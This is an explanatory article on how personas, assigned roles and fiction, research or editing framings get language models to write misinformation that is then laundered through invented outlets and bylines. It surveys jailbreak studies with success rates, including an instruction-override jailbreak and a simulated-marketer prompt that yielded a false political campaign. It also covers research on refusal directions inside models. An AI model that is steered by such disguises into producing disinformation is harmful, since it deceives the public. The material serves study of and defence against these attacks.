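# Using personas and framing to launder misinformation through AI models

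## What it means to launder misinformation through an AI model

Laundering misinformation through an AI model means having the model write or rework a false or misleading claim, then publishing the text so that readers cannot tell where the claim came from. A user can hide the purpose of a request from the model, for instance by presenting a hoax as a short story, a tactic that became useful only when developers began training models to refuse some requests. A publisher can also hide the claim's origin from readers, for instance by printing it under the name of a journalist who does not exist, a practice much older than AI.

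### How a language model answers or refuses

A large language model is a program that continues text. Software splits the user's prompt into short pieces called tokens, and the model calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The probabilities come from training on a very large body of writing. This procedure does not check whether a sentence is true, although developers can connect a model to a search engine or a database. Germani and Spitale (2026) point out in *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* that models therefore produce plausible text rather than verified claims. They add that telling a model to act as a cardiologist may change its answer but does not give it a cardiologist's expertise.

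A model rarely receives only the user's words. A company that runs a chatbot usually places a system prompt before them, a standing set of instructions about the model's task, tone and limits that the user does not normally see. The user can then give the model a job or character, such as news writer (an assigned role), claim an identity of their own, such as researcher (a claimed role), or state a setting or purpose for the request, such as fiction or editing (its framing). The model usually cannot verify what users say about their identity or purpose. For example, it cannot contact a university to confirm that a researcher works there.

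After the main training, developers teach models to refuse certain requests. They give the model examples of requests it should decline, reward the answers they want, and employ testers to look for gaps. The model learns a tendency to refuse, which can vary with the wording of a request. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something it was trained to refuse. Some jailbreaks depend on technical tricks, while others use little more than a role or an innocent-sounding reason.

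Researchers measure how well jailbreaks work by the attack success rate, the share of test requests that yield usable output and no refusal. This rate doesn't measure whether anyone would believe the output. In *JailNewsBench*, a test of how readily models write fake news, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) had three models read every output and discarded it if any model found a refusal or garbled language. An article can pass that filter but ignore the false claim and report the facts, so they separately scored how closely each article followed the malicious instruction.

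### Misinformation and its relatives

Misinformation is a false or misleading claim, whatever the intent of the person spreading it. Disinformation is misinformation spread by someone who means to deceive. If a rival invents a rumour to ruin a shopkeeper and a neighbour repeats it in good faith, the rival is spreading disinformation and the neighbour only misinformation. Both may use the same words, so you can't tell from the text alone which it is.

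Researchers define false and misleading content differently. Korta (2018), in *Fake News, Conspiracy Theories, and Lies*, a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, uses a Cold War definition of disinformation as false or incomplete information passed to a chosen person, group or country. Kaneko and colleagues use the narrower term "fake news" for news articles that are intentionally and verifiably false and could mislead readers. A misleading arrangement of true facts would count as disinformation under the first definition but would not easily fit the second.

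Propaganda is a deliberate, systematic attempt to shape what people perceive, think and do, in the interest of whoever makes it. Korta takes this definition from the communication scholars Garth Jowett and Victoria O'Donnell. It does not require falsehood, so a government that publishes accurate harvest figures every day to make its neighbour look poor is making propaganda.

An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it. Martin and Shapiro (2019), in *Trends in Online Foreign Influence Efforts*, listed 53 coordinated campaigns by one state to affect politics in another, targeting 24 countries between 2013 and 2018. Parties, companies and private groups can also run influence operations, at home or abroad. Detecting one requires looking at the whole campaign, because a single post from an ordinary-looking account may reveal nothing until someone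 compares it with hundreds of others. Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *IO Factory*, built a simulator of whole campaigns with up to 100,000 artificial users, reasoning that isolated messages cannot reveal them.

### Where the idea of information laundering came from

The American communication scholar Adam Klein named the process while studying white supremacist websites. In *A Space for Hate*, a book whose introduction dates from about 2009, he examined 26 of these sites and asked how a student looking for history could end up reading Holocaust denial that passed for scholarship. He compared this to money laundering, with hate-based information as the illegitimate currency. It moves through search engines and linked websites and comes out looking like ordinary knowledge.

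Klein turned the comparison into a theory in a 2012 paper, *Slipping Racism into the Mainstream*. According to Korta, the theory rests on four parts of the web: search engines, news and research sites, political blogs and social networks. Racist claims pass between them and gain respectability from the material they appear alongside. One of Klein's examples was the false story that Barack Obama was born outside the United States, which he traced to racist online forums. His model showed the channels but did not include a sequence of stages.

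In *Online Information Laundering*, a policy brief published in January 2018, Meleshevich and Schafer took the three stages from the practice of investigators who trace criminal money. Korta added the same stages to Klein's model that March.

**Placement** is the point of entry. Just as a criminal often pays in money through a shell company with no visible link to its owner, a propagandist needs an account or website that hides who controls it. New accounts attract suspicion, so operators prefer old ones with some history of ordinary activity. Meleshevich and Schafer give the example of "Jenna Abrams", a Twitter account dating from 2014 that posted on a wide range of subjects, many of them not political. Established publications quoted her. In 2017 Twitter linked the account to the Internet Research Agency, a Kremlin-funded organisation in St Petersburg.

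**Layering** hides where the claim came from. Money launderers do this by moving money through banks and middlemen in several countries. Online, one site repeats the claim, another cites that site, and a third cites the second, until the nearest citation points to a source that looks respectable. Some people in the chain know they are helping to hide the source, but many do not.

**Integration** is the stage at which trusted news outlets adopt the claim or real users spread it widely. Meleshevich and Schafer argue that a misleading rumour is then almost impossible to combat, even after fact-checkers debunk it. They support this with cases rather than measurements, and concede that proving the impact of disinformation on anyone is an enormous undertaking.

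The fullest test of the model came from the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga. *Information Laundering in the Nordic-Baltic Region* (Carrasco Rodríguez, 2020) followed 32 stories through 570 outlets and other actors in eight countries. One story, about a private Norwegian group's visit to Crimea, was distorted through a series of fairly small changes. The group's leader said that the peninsula belonged to Russia, and the Russian state agency RIA Novosti framed the trip as though the delegation were official. Later the same day another Russian outlet added an American delegation, and others attached headlines about European countries changing their minds.

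Carrasco Rodríguez defines information as laundered only when intermediaries distort it, for example through a skewed translation or a citation that does not support the text. Sharing or translating a story unchanged only multiplies its apparent sources, which she calls source magnification. Meleshevich and Schafer use the term more loosely. Their main example of layering is the release of stolen emails belonging to John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign. US intelligence officials concluded that Russian intelligence had released them through two invented personas and, indirectly, through WikiLeaks. The deception was about who released the emails and did not depend on altering their text.

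The looser definition suits language models better, since a model can reword an entire article without changing the claim in it. Under this definition, information laundering means passing a claim through intermediaries until its true origin is hidden and it looks credible. The claim may be true, but laundering misinformation means doing this with a false or misleading one.

Laundering misinformation does not require the internet. In the 1980s, the KGB's Operation Denver tried to blame the United States for AIDS. *Infektion's Evolution* (Linvill and Warren, 2023), a report from Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, uses the term "narrative laundering" for a Russia-linked campaign that combined Operation Denver's methods with digital tools, including AI. The newer campaign spread its stories faster, in greater volume and at lower cost.

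### Hiding the purpose and hiding the origin

An invented example shows how the two disguises work together. Tull lives in the town of Marrowby and has a grudge against its council. He wants people to believe the council has voted to replace the ducks on the town pond with clockwork ones, although no such vote has taken place.

If Tull asked a chatbot for a false news story to fool his neighbours, the model might refuse. He might instead say he needs a newspaper article for a comic novel, give the model the role of a local reporter, or paste in his own draft and ask only for better grammar. Any of these might get him a tidy article with a quotation from an imaginary councillor. He has hidden his purpose from the model, but he has not yet laundered the story, because if he posts it on his own page, everyone in Marrowby can see that it comes from someone who often complains about the council.

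The other disguise starts after the model has written the article. In the placement stage, Tull publishes it under an invented reporter's name on a website he has set up, the *Marrowby Courier*. In the layering stage, a second website, also his, reports that "local media" have revealed the duck plan, and a real birdwatcher, upset by the plan, links to that website from a blog. In the integration stage, a regional radio presenter reads the story out and credits the blog. A listener who tries to check it will find three sources that seem to agree, and neither Tull nor the chatbot will be among them.

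Each disguise also works alone:

| | Readers can see that it comes from Tull | Readers cannot see that it comes from Tull |
|---|---|---|
| **Tull tells the model what he wants** | He asks for a hoax, the model complies, and he posts it on his own page | He asks for a hoax, the model complies, and the *Courier* prints it |
| **Tull hides what he wants from the model** | He says it is for a novel, then posts it as fact on his own page | He says it is for a novel, and the *Courier* prints it |

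The case in the top row is quite possible in practice. Models do not refuse every plain request for a false article, and Tull could also use an open-weight model, one whose parameters he can download and run on his own computer without the developer's oversight. He could even write the article himself, as propagandists did for most of history. He would then not have to hide his purpose from anyone until he published the article.

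Germani and Spitale put both disguises under "deceptive framing", which includes steering a model towards manipulative text and manufacturing authority for what it writes. That is sensible as a rule for honest users, but anyone trying to stop the practice needs to separate the two, because different people can notice them. The company that runs the model can see Tull's requests but may never learn about the *Courier*, while the birdwatcher can see only the *Courier*. Companies publish some of what they see in threat reports, which describe misuse that they found on their own services and stopped. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), for example, covers seven kinds of harm, including influence operations.

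A model can also help directly with the second disguise. If Tull copies an article from a known propaganda outlet, a reader can find the original by pasting a sentence into a search engine, but that search may find nothing if a model has reworded the article first. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026), a survey of the research, describes a group of studies on rewriting misleading content so that it escapes detection or moderation.

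### Cases at the edge

A novelist asks a model for a news bulletin about the ducks of Marrowby, which a character in her book will hear on the radio. Her request may match Tull's word for word, but she has told the truth about her purpose and her readers know they are holding a novel, so there is no disguise of either kind. Anyone who can see where the text ends up can easily tell her case from Tull's, but this is hard for the model, which receives the same words from both people. A developer who trains the model to refuse such requests will therefore stop the novelist along with Tull.

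Satirical publications also print false statements, but the masthead shows readers that they are satire. If somebody copies an article without the masthead, readers may believe it and spread misinformation in good faith. Carrasco Rodríguez allows for this, since in her model the first distortion may be accidental and some participants do not know that they are taking part. Someone who removes the masthead on purpose is laundering misinformation, but the satirist who wrote the article is not.

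A partisan opinion article in which every fact is correct is not misinformation merely because it takes a side. A careful selection of true facts can mislead, and people will disagree about where that begins, but a columnist who drafts a fair if one-sided piece with a model and signs it has deceived nobody. If a foreign ministry publishes the same article under the name of an invented local writer, it hides the article's origin, as the people behind the Podesta release did. That is information laundering, and as part of a campaign it is an influence operation, even though the article contains no misinformation. Carrasco Rodríguez, who starts from false or deceitful information, would probably exclude this case.

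A historian might want a wartime propaganda leaflet translated into English. A faithful translation repeats every lie in the leaflet, so a model that refused to repeat them would be useless for this work. The historian prints the translation with a note saying who issued the leaflet and when, so readers know its origin. An unaltered translation is also not laundering under Carrasco Rodríguez's definition, although she lists deceitful translation, which drops or adds material to change the meaning, as a laundering technique. But anyone can claim to be a historian, and an operator who wants the leaflet's claims in a new language can make the same request and publish the translation without the note.

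Finally, a model may make an error without being prompted to. It might tell a visitor that Marrowby's bridge dates from 1740 instead of 1840. Such an error, known as a hallucination, is misinformation, because the definition disregards intent. It is not disinformation, so Kaneko and colleagues exclude model errors from their test. According to *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), a survey of attitudes to AI, hallucination remains a common concern in ordinary use, and many users skip the necessary checks. A visitor who repeats the wrong date has made a mistake. But if Tull learns that the date is wrong and prints it in the *Courier* anyway, attributing it to a historian he invented, he has laundered it without having to hide anything from the model.

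## Personas and framings, and why they change a model's answer

Tull tells a chatbot to act as a local reporter, then prints its article under an invented reporter's name. People who study AI might call either reporter a persona. They also use the word for the person a user claims to be and for the kind of reader a text is meant to persuade. These four kinds of persona need separate names because some can get a request past a model, while others matter only to readers.

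### Four things called a persona

An assigned role, such as local reporter, is an instruction to the model, so it is neither true nor false. Many ordinary products depend on assigned roles. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models*, mention school tutors, game characters and simulated customers who react to a new product. They gave four Chinese models a range of roles, from "a good person" to various politicians and businesspeople, and asked each model to comment on 240 social groups. Across more than 1.4 million answers, the refusal rate depended on both the role and the wording of the question. The experiment measured insults and stereotypes rather than false claims, but it shows that refusal does not depend on the topic alone.

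A user who claims a role, by contrast, is making a factual statement. Tull is lying if he says he is a media researcher at a university, but a real one could type the same sentence truthfully.

A target profile describes the audience for a text, such as retired anglers who already distrust the council. Marketers also call this a persona. Liu and colleagues distinguish role-playing from personalisation, in which a model adapts its answers to information about its user. A target profile works in much the same way as personalisation, but it describes other people, who will see the finished text but not the prompt. It hides nothing from the model and may even reveal the user's intent, since an honest reporter has little reason to ask for an article that will alarm anglers.

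A false byline credits a published text to an invented author or to a real person who didn't write it. It deceives readers after the model has finished writing, and the name doesn't have to appear in any prompt.

### Five ways to frame a request

Users can frame a request by describing its purpose or claim a role by describing themselves, and they often do both. The table shows how Tull could use each of the main framings to get his story about the clockwork ducks.

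| Framing | What Tull asks for | What it hides | Who asks for the same thing honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction or simulation | A newspaper article for a comic novel, or for a practice campaign | He will publish the text as fact | Novelists, game designers, emergency planners running an exercise |
| Research or teaching | A sample hoax for a lesson on spotting hoaxes | Nobody will study the sample | Teachers, fact-checkers, people who build detectors |
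| Editing or translation | Better grammar in a draft that he pastes in | The draft is false and he knows it | Subeditors, translators, people writing in a second language |
| Purpose unsaid | A short article on the council's vote about the ducks | He made up the vote | Almost everyone, since few people explain why they want a text |
| Splitting the task | A councillor's quotation in one chat and a paragraph on clockwork birds in another | The parts belong to one false story | Anyone who writes in stages |

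The research framing is awkward for developers because some researchers do need false articles. Kaneko and colleagues wrote about 300,000 instructions for falsifying real news stories, in 22 languages, to test how models respond. One of their disguises adds a line presenting the task as research, which in their case was true. They restricted access to the finished prompts because anyone could have used them immediately.

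When a user asks a model to edit or translate a draft containing a false claim, the user has already supplied the claim and the model only has to improve or convert the text. To refuse because the draft is false, the model would need some sign that it is.

A user who does not state a purpose may not know that anything is wrong with the question. *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who does not know that acetaminophen and Tylenol are the same drug and asks why one is safer than the other. A model that answers the question as asked will give misinformation to someone who wanted to learn.

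When Tull splits his task, each part is harmless on its own, and a model would be wrong to refuse a paragraph about clockwork birds. Only somebody who could see his separate chats together would notice what he was assembling. Splitting a task is different from the similarly named technical trick of cutting a forbidden word into fragments so that the model does not react to it. JailNewsBench tests an assigned role and a research framing, but none of its five disguises uses fiction, editing or splitting, so its results cannot show how models respond to those.

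### A refused request, repeated as a simulation

Lin Tian and Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, of the University of Technology Sydney, described a small test of these disguises in *How we tricked AI chatbots into creating misinformation* (2025). They asked a commercial language model directly for disinformation about Australian political parties, and it refused. They then presented the request as a simulation and gave the model the role of a helpful social media marketer working on general strategy. It produced a whole campaign, with platform-specific posts, a hashtag plan and ideas for pictures, that falsely described the Labor Party's policy on superannuation, Australia's retirement savings system, as a kind of inheritance tax.

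The test shows that a model can refuse a request in one form and fulfil it in another. The second prompt added a role, a simulated setting and a harmless business purpose all at once, so the test does not show which of them mattered. Tian and Rizoiu report that several popular models behaved in the same way, but they give no counts, so we cannot tell from their article how often the disguise works.

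Tian and Rizoiu attribute the result to "shallow safety alignment", a term used by researchers at Princeton and Google. On this account, safety training mostly affects the first five to ten tokens of an answer, or about three to seven words. A model that starts with an apology usually goes on to refuse. A model that starts to comply usually carries on, because its training data contain few examples of an answer that begins helpfully and then stops. Tian and Rizoiu compare a model with shallow alignment to a nightclub guard who checks only minimal identification.

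This would explain why the model did not stop halfway through its campaign, but not why the simulation led to a different opening. Tian and Rizoiu write that their experiments confirmed the weakness, but they changed the request and let the model choose its opening words. Their result is consistent with shallow alignment and with other explanations.

### Why a false article is hard to recognise

Instructions for making a bomb are dangerous whoever asks for them, so a developer can train a model to react to their content. The wording of a news story, however, may not show whether it is misinformation. "The council voted by five to four to replace the ducks" is misinformation only if the vote did not take place. Tull's intention to deceive depends on what he knows about the vote and what he plans to do with the article, and he doesn't have to mention either.

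Kaneko and colleagues showed nine models the articles that those models had falsified, along with the factual originals, and asked whether each article contained false information. They scored the answers by F1, which rewards a model for catching fakes and penalises it for flagging true articles as false. Guessing would score about 50. GPT-5 did best with 68.2, and the small model Llama3-8B scored 56.3. Newer models may do better, especially if they can search the web, but a search will not help much with an invented vote in a town that no newspaper covers.

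For the six models whose internals they could inspect, the researchers also trained a simple classifier to sort the articles using the numbers inside the model. It scored between 66.0 and 82.6, beating the model's own answers every time. They conclude that models hold more information about whether news is true or false than their answers show. But the classifier may have learned partly to recognise machine writing, because a model had written every fake article in this test and a news outlet had supplied every factual one.

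### When helpfulness and refusal conflict

A model that has the relevant facts may still comply with a request that contradicts them. Chen and colleagues chose 50 drugs that are sold under both a brand name and a generic name. Earlier tests had shown that their five models could match these names almost perfectly. They asked the models to write text that treated the two names as different drugs. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 requests, and Llama3-8B complied with 47. Llama3-70B refused most often, in 21 cases.

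The researchers then changed only the prompt. When they told the models that they could reject the request, GPT-4o rejected 31 of the 50 requests and GPT-4 rejected 32. When they also reminded the models to recall the facts about the drugs, each model rejected 47 and gave the correct reason. Both models could have matched the drug names from the start, so a lack of knowledge cannot explain why they complied at first. Chen and colleagues attribute the compliance to training that rewards helpfulness. That is plausible, but they did not compare models trained to weight helpfulness differently, so the experiment is stronger evidence for the behaviour than for its cause.

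The best-known theory of such conflicts comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and these objectives usually agree. A jailbreak can exploit what the paper calls competing objectives by creating a situation where the model can refuse only by disobeying a harmless instruction or writing something very improbable.

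The researchers tested this by telling models to begin their answers with a phrase of cheerful agreement. Models tend to follow this instruction because it is harmless, and a refusal would be an odd way to continue after such an opening. GPT-4 then gave information that it otherwise withheld. When the researchers replaced the cheerful phrase with a plain greeting, the effect disappeared. This is much better evidence about opening words than the Sydney test, because only the opening changed.

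Wei and colleagues explained role-play in a similar way. A popular jailbreak of the time, DAN ("Do Anything Now"), gave the model detailed instructions for playing a character without restrictions. They suggested that following those instructions competed with refusing. For role-play, this was an interpretation, since they did not test which of the DAN prompt's instructions mattered.

Other researchers have extended the theory to framings. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a harmful request disguised as an innocent educational question, which may lead the model to put helpfulness first. *Helpful, harmless, honest*, a critique of training by human feedback, mentions reports of models supplying dangerous information when the prompt described a situation where it would serve a harmless purpose. These examples illustrate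 the theory but don't test it. The taxonomy calls competing objectives a prominent hypothesis and describes the reasons safeguards fail as "insufficiently understood".

If the theory is right, users should find it easy to get a model to write a false news article. Models routinely write articles, so the tendency to help is strong, and the possible harm is usually less obvious than in a request about weapons. This is an inference from the theory, though, and the experiments on opening words were not designed to test it.

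### Wording and missing examples

The other explanation in *Jailbroken* is mismatched generalisation. A model learns to write from an enormous variety of text but learns to refuse from a much smaller set of examples, so it may be able to carry out kinds of request it was never trained to refuse. The clearest demonstration used Base64, which encodes ordinary text as strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 could read requests in this code and often answered those it would have refused in plain English, including some for misinformation. Wei and colleagues also suggested that asking for an article in the style of a particular website, such as one known for fake news, could work for the same reason. Prompts based on their two explanations, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, got answers to more than 96% of the harmful requests they tried, but the models, which included GPT-4 and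 Claude v1.3, are now long out of date.

If safety training covers some wordings better than others, refusals may depend more on a request's wording than on its purpose. Kaneko and colleagues provide evidence of this for fake news. Their basic instruction already told the model to insert fabricated details into a real article. Adding a sentence that openly described the task as producing fake news cut GPT-5's rate of usable output from 51.2% to 10.2%, even though the user's aim was the same.

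Detectors can also make the opposite mistake and flag a harmless prompt because it is disguised. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) trained classifiers to recognise harmful prompts from a model's internal activity. For both Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, classifiers trained only on undisguised prompts flagged every harmless prompt wrapped in a jailbreak template. Adding wrapped harmless prompts to the training data fixed this in both models. A detector could make the same kind of error with a novelist whose request happens to look like a jailbreak.

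Fake news seems to be one of the subjects that safety data cover thinly. Kaneko and colleagues used GPT-5 to sort the contents of seven public datasets that researchers use to train or test models for safety. It identified 1,397 items about fake news and 17,558 toxic items, a ratio of more than twelve to one. They report these as 0.33% and 4.20% of the total, but they calculated the percentages from a total of 417,787, while the dataset sizes they list add up to 517,787. The correct shares are about 0.27% and 3.4%.

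The imbalance comes from the larger collections. Two small sets of test prompts, AdvBench and JBB, contain more fake news than toxic material. The count could not include the private data that companies also use to train their models, so nobody outside those companies can say whether that data has the same imbalance.

A shortage of examples could well weaken refusals of fake news, but counting the examples does not prove it. Kaneko and colleagues tried to compare the defences directly by rewriting their instructions to ask for toxic or biased text instead of fake news. They concluded that models defend less well against fake news. However, the differences they report, between 1.9 and 5.4 percentage points, all have minus signs, which according to their own key mean that fake news was harder to obtain. Either the key or the conclusion must be wrong, so the link between scarce examples and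 weak refusals remains a conjecture.

### What a direction inside a model is

Researchers can tell from prompts and answers when a refusal fails, but not how. To find out how, they have looked for refusal inside open-weight models, where they can measure and change it.

A model represents each token in a prompt as a long list of numbers, called activations, and adjusts the list in a series of layers. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers for each token. Just as two numbers can mark a point on a map, these 4,096 numbers mark a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. A direction is a way of moving through that space.

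To find a direction for refusal, researchers give the model a few hundred harmful requests and a few hundred harmless ones. They record the activations at the same layer and the same place in each prompt, average them for each group, and subtract:

direction = average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests

Suppose each list had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The difference would be (4, 0), so the direction would depend only on the first number. In practice, researchers then scale the difference to a standard length. The further a new prompt's activations extend along this direction, the more strongly the signal is present.

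Researchers can also add the direction to the activations as the model writes, or remove the part of the activations that lies along it. If this changes the model's behaviour, and a random direction of the same size does not, then the direction helps to cause the behaviour. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Andy Arditi and colleagues did this for refusal in 2024. Removing the refusal direction stopped models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

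*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) contrasts Arditi's finding that refusal amounts to one direction with later work that found several independent directions, and concludes that the question remains open. A single direction can still be useful for controlling refusal even if it is only part of the mechanism.

### What a role does to refusal

Chua and colleagues separated two directions in a model's activations. One, the harm signal, tracks whether the model represents a request as harmful. The other, the refusal signal, tracks whether it is about to refuse. They measured both in Llama-3.1-8B during successful jailbreaks. When the attacker used the DAN character, the harm signal remained strong but the refusal signal fell. When the attacker reworded the request to sound innocent, the harm signal fell. In both cases, the signal that had fallen returned over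 the first 32 tokens of the answer, by which time the model had started to comply.

This qualifies Tian and Rizoiu's claim that a model is not truly aware of what is harmful. Whatever awareness would mean here, these activations did carry a signal for harm, but the signal did not produce a refusal. The reworded requests also succeeded while the refusal signal was still active, which does not fit neatly with the paper's general conclusion that jailbreaks work by suppressing refusal.

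If the pattern holds for misinformation, a role and an innocent rewording would need different remedies, because the role interferes with refusing and the rewording interferes with recognising harm. But the harmful prompts that defined these directions came from AdvBench, which covers harmful requests in general. Kaneko and colleagues count only 35 of its 520 items as concerning fake news. A plausible article about a council vote might not produce much of a harm signal.

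Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, tested whether a persona can cause refusal to fail. They extracted a direction for a compliant persona and added it to the activations of two small models while the models processed 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate fell from 97.4% to 1.6%. Removing the persona direction at layer 20 returned the rate to 96.8%, while removing a random direction at a nearby layer left it at 1.6%. Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate fell less, from 69.0% to 31.9%, and removing the persona direction also restored it.

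The persona direction was nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, so it was not simply its opposite. Adding the refusal direction in a late layer partly restored refusals, but adding it in an early layer did not. Zhong and Li infer that the model still computes that it should refuse, but the persona keeps this result from affecting the answer.

Their experiment is good evidence that persona and refusal interact, but it differs considerably from what Tull does. They inserted numbers into the model, whereas he can only type prompts. Their persona was also designed to comply, unlike a news writer. Fewer refusals did not always mean more usable answers. In Llama, 42% of the replies complied and 56% were incoherent or otherwise unusable.

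Bosco and Srinivasan studied typed role-play prompts across several types of model. Most language models are transformers, which use attention to compare each token with the earlier ones. Falcon-Mamba is a state-space model, which instead updates a running summary with every token. After rotating one model's space to line up with the other's, the researchers found essentially the same refusal direction in both types. They then built a defence that strengthens this direction for the whole answer when a detector flags a prompt as harmful.

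On Falcon-Mamba, the defence cut the success rate of fictional framing from 87.0% to 16.5%, but that of role-play only from 81.5% to 30.0%. With the defence running, 169 of the 200 replies to role-play prompts opened with a disclaimer, and 28 of the replies then clearly went on to give the harmful answer. This suggests that the character, which was still in the prompt, kept influencing the text as the model wrote.

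Bosco and Srinivasan found that the role-play wording adds a direction of its own to the activations, separate from refusal. They tried changing each direction alone and then both together, in a version of the defence that suppressed the role at a single layer:

| Change to Falcon-Mamba's activations | Success rate of role-play |
|---|---|
| None | 81.5% |
| Suppress the role direction | 79.5% |
| Strengthen the refusal direction | 38.0% |
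| Do both | 17.5% |

Suppressing the role had almost no effect by itself but helped a good deal once refusal was stronger. Fictional framing doesn't give the model a character to play, and strengthening refusal countered most of its effect. At least in this model, fiction and assigned roles seem to work differently, even though a user may treat them as interchangeable ways to disguise a request.

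The remedy did not carry over well to other models. On Mistral-7B, a transformer, strengthening refusal alone raised the success rate of role-play from 63.5% to 78.0%. In a separate test, changing both directions lowered it from 86.0% to 51.0%. Against a more elaborate persona prompt, the combined method reduced Mistral's rate from 97.0% to 5.0%. Without the remedy, that prompt succeeded only 1.0% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B. The remedy failed in different ways on RWKV-6, a recurrent model, and Zamba2, which mixes attention with a state-space design.

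Part of the difference depends on where in the model researchers look. In the two transformers, the role and refusal directions are similar in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Removing the role there also removes much of the added refusal. The directions are almost unrelated in the attention mechanism's output just before it is added to that total, so researchers can change one there without disturbing the other.

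Bosco and Srinivasan do not present this as a better defence, and a fixed refusal triggered by the same detector would do just as well. Their experiment is more useful as an explanation, because it shows in working models that role-play can have an effect that stronger refusal does not remove. Their tests, too, used general harmful requests rather than news articles.

### How far a role moves a model from its usual character

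Developers train chat models to behave as a helpful assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when a prompt asks a model to play a different character. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic and Oxford, used three open-weight models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They had each model answer 240 questions in 275 roles and averaged its activations for each role.

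The roles differed most along a scale from helpful professions, such as reviewer and consultant, to fantastical figures, such as ghost and bard. The ordinary assistant was at the professional end. The researchers defined the assistant axis as the ordinary assistant's average activations minus the average across the roles, which measures how far a model has moved from its usual character.

The researchers then tried 1,100 prompts that told the model to play a character likely to go along with a harmful question. Between 65.3% and 88.5% of the answers were harmful, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when they asked the questions without a character. Pushing the activations towards the assistant end of the axis reduced the harm, and the model often gave a harmless answer instead of refusing. In two of the models, the researchers also stopped the activations from falling below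 a set point on the axis, a method they call activation capping. This cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering the models' performance on tests of general ability.

These interventions show that moving a model away from the assistant persona can contribute to harmful answers, but distance only partly explains them. Distance correlated moderately with the rate of harmful answers, between 0.39 and 0.52. The angel and demon personas are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers.

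The axis may therefore be less relevant to the roles that suit misinformation, such as news writer or marketer, which are more like a consultant than a ghost. Lu and colleagues found that models given roles such as lawyer or researcher typically still described themselves as AI assistants. The marketer role in the Sydney test may have worked mainly by making the request look like ordinary business, without moving the model far from its usual character. This is only a guess, because nobody has measured it for that test.

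The evidence on editing is more direct. In long simulated conversations, Lu and colleagues found that requests to edit and refine a text kept models close to the assistant end, while requests to write in a particular author's voice moved them away from it. When Tull pastes in his article about the ducks and asks for better grammar, the model is probably behaving just as it does for an honest subeditor. If so, holding it to its usual character would make little difference, because correcting grammar is part of that character and nothing in the draft shows that the vote never happened.

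## How much framing raises compliance in experiments

Experiments can measure how often framing works even when nobody can explain why. Researchers ask a model for the same false content with and without the framing and compare how often it complies. At the extremes, one framing roughly halved a chatbot's compliance, and another raised a different chatbot's compliance from 0% to 100%. The effect depends on the model, the subject and how openly the plain request asked for something false.

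### Naming the task and disguising it

JailNewsBench covers more countries and languages than any earlier test of this kind. Kaneko and colleagues sampled local news from 34 regions and had GPT-5 write an instruction for falsifying each article to serve a financial, political, social or psychological motive. In their example, the instruction turns a report about a successful Irish rugby team into a story of a club close to collapse. They gave these instructions to nine models in three settings: as written, with an added sentence that described the task as fake news, and with one of five jailbreaks. The table gives the attack success rates for six of the models.

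| Model | Task named as fake news | Fabrication requested without that name | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10.2% | 51.2% | 75.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 12.5% | 49.8% | 77.6% |
| Claude 4 | 11.8% | 47.3% | 76.1% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 13.7% | 64.1% | 82.0% |
| Llama3-8B | 20.3% | 65.8% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.4% | 69.2% | 86.3% |

All nine models followed this order, and in every one the larger rise came from not naming fake news in the request. For GPT-5, that omission added 41 percentage points and the jailbreaks added another 24. The measured effect of a jailbreak therefore depends heavily on the baseline. GPT-5's success rate with jailbreaks was about seven times its rate for the request that named fake news, but only about one and a half times its rate for the request that didn't. The second comparison is closer to real use, since an operator has no reason to call the article fake.

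In one of the paper's side experiments, the researchers tried a prompt from earlier work that asks for a piece of news but not for anything false. GPT-5's success rate on it was about 43%, which is 32.4 points below its jailbreak rate. A model has little reason to refuse such a request, so the filter probably discarded many answers for another reason, such as the model asking which subject the user wanted. If so, the success rates partly reflect how clearly a prompt specifies an article, as well as how willing the model is to falsify one.

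### The five jailbreaks compared

An appendix breaks the results down by jailbreak. These are the figures for GPT-5, with the average harm score of the articles on a scale from 0 to 4:

| What the jailbreak adds to the instruction | Success rate | Harm score |
|---|---|---|
| An assigned role | 76.2% | 2.7 |
| An order to ignore earlier instructions | 78.0% | 3.0 |
| A claim that the task is research | 71.7% | 2.8 |
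| A ban on writing fake news, followed by a question about how it would look | 74.6% | 2.6 |
| 512 tokens of unrelated news | 76.0% | 2.3 |

Unrelated news, which contains no role or excuse, worked about as well as an assigned role, with the two within two points of each other in all nine models. A role may therefore get a request past a model partly because any role makes the prompt longer or less familiar. In every model, though, the articles written with a role scored higher for harm than those written after unrelated news.

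The prompts in the appendix cast the model as an opportunist, a political agitator, a social activist or a propagandist, although the main text describes the role as a news writer. Most of these prompts also state an intention to mislead or manipulate, so we can't tell from the experiment how well an ordinary journalist's role would work. The research framing also told the model to ignore its restrictions, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the framing itself. It was the least successful of the five against GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.

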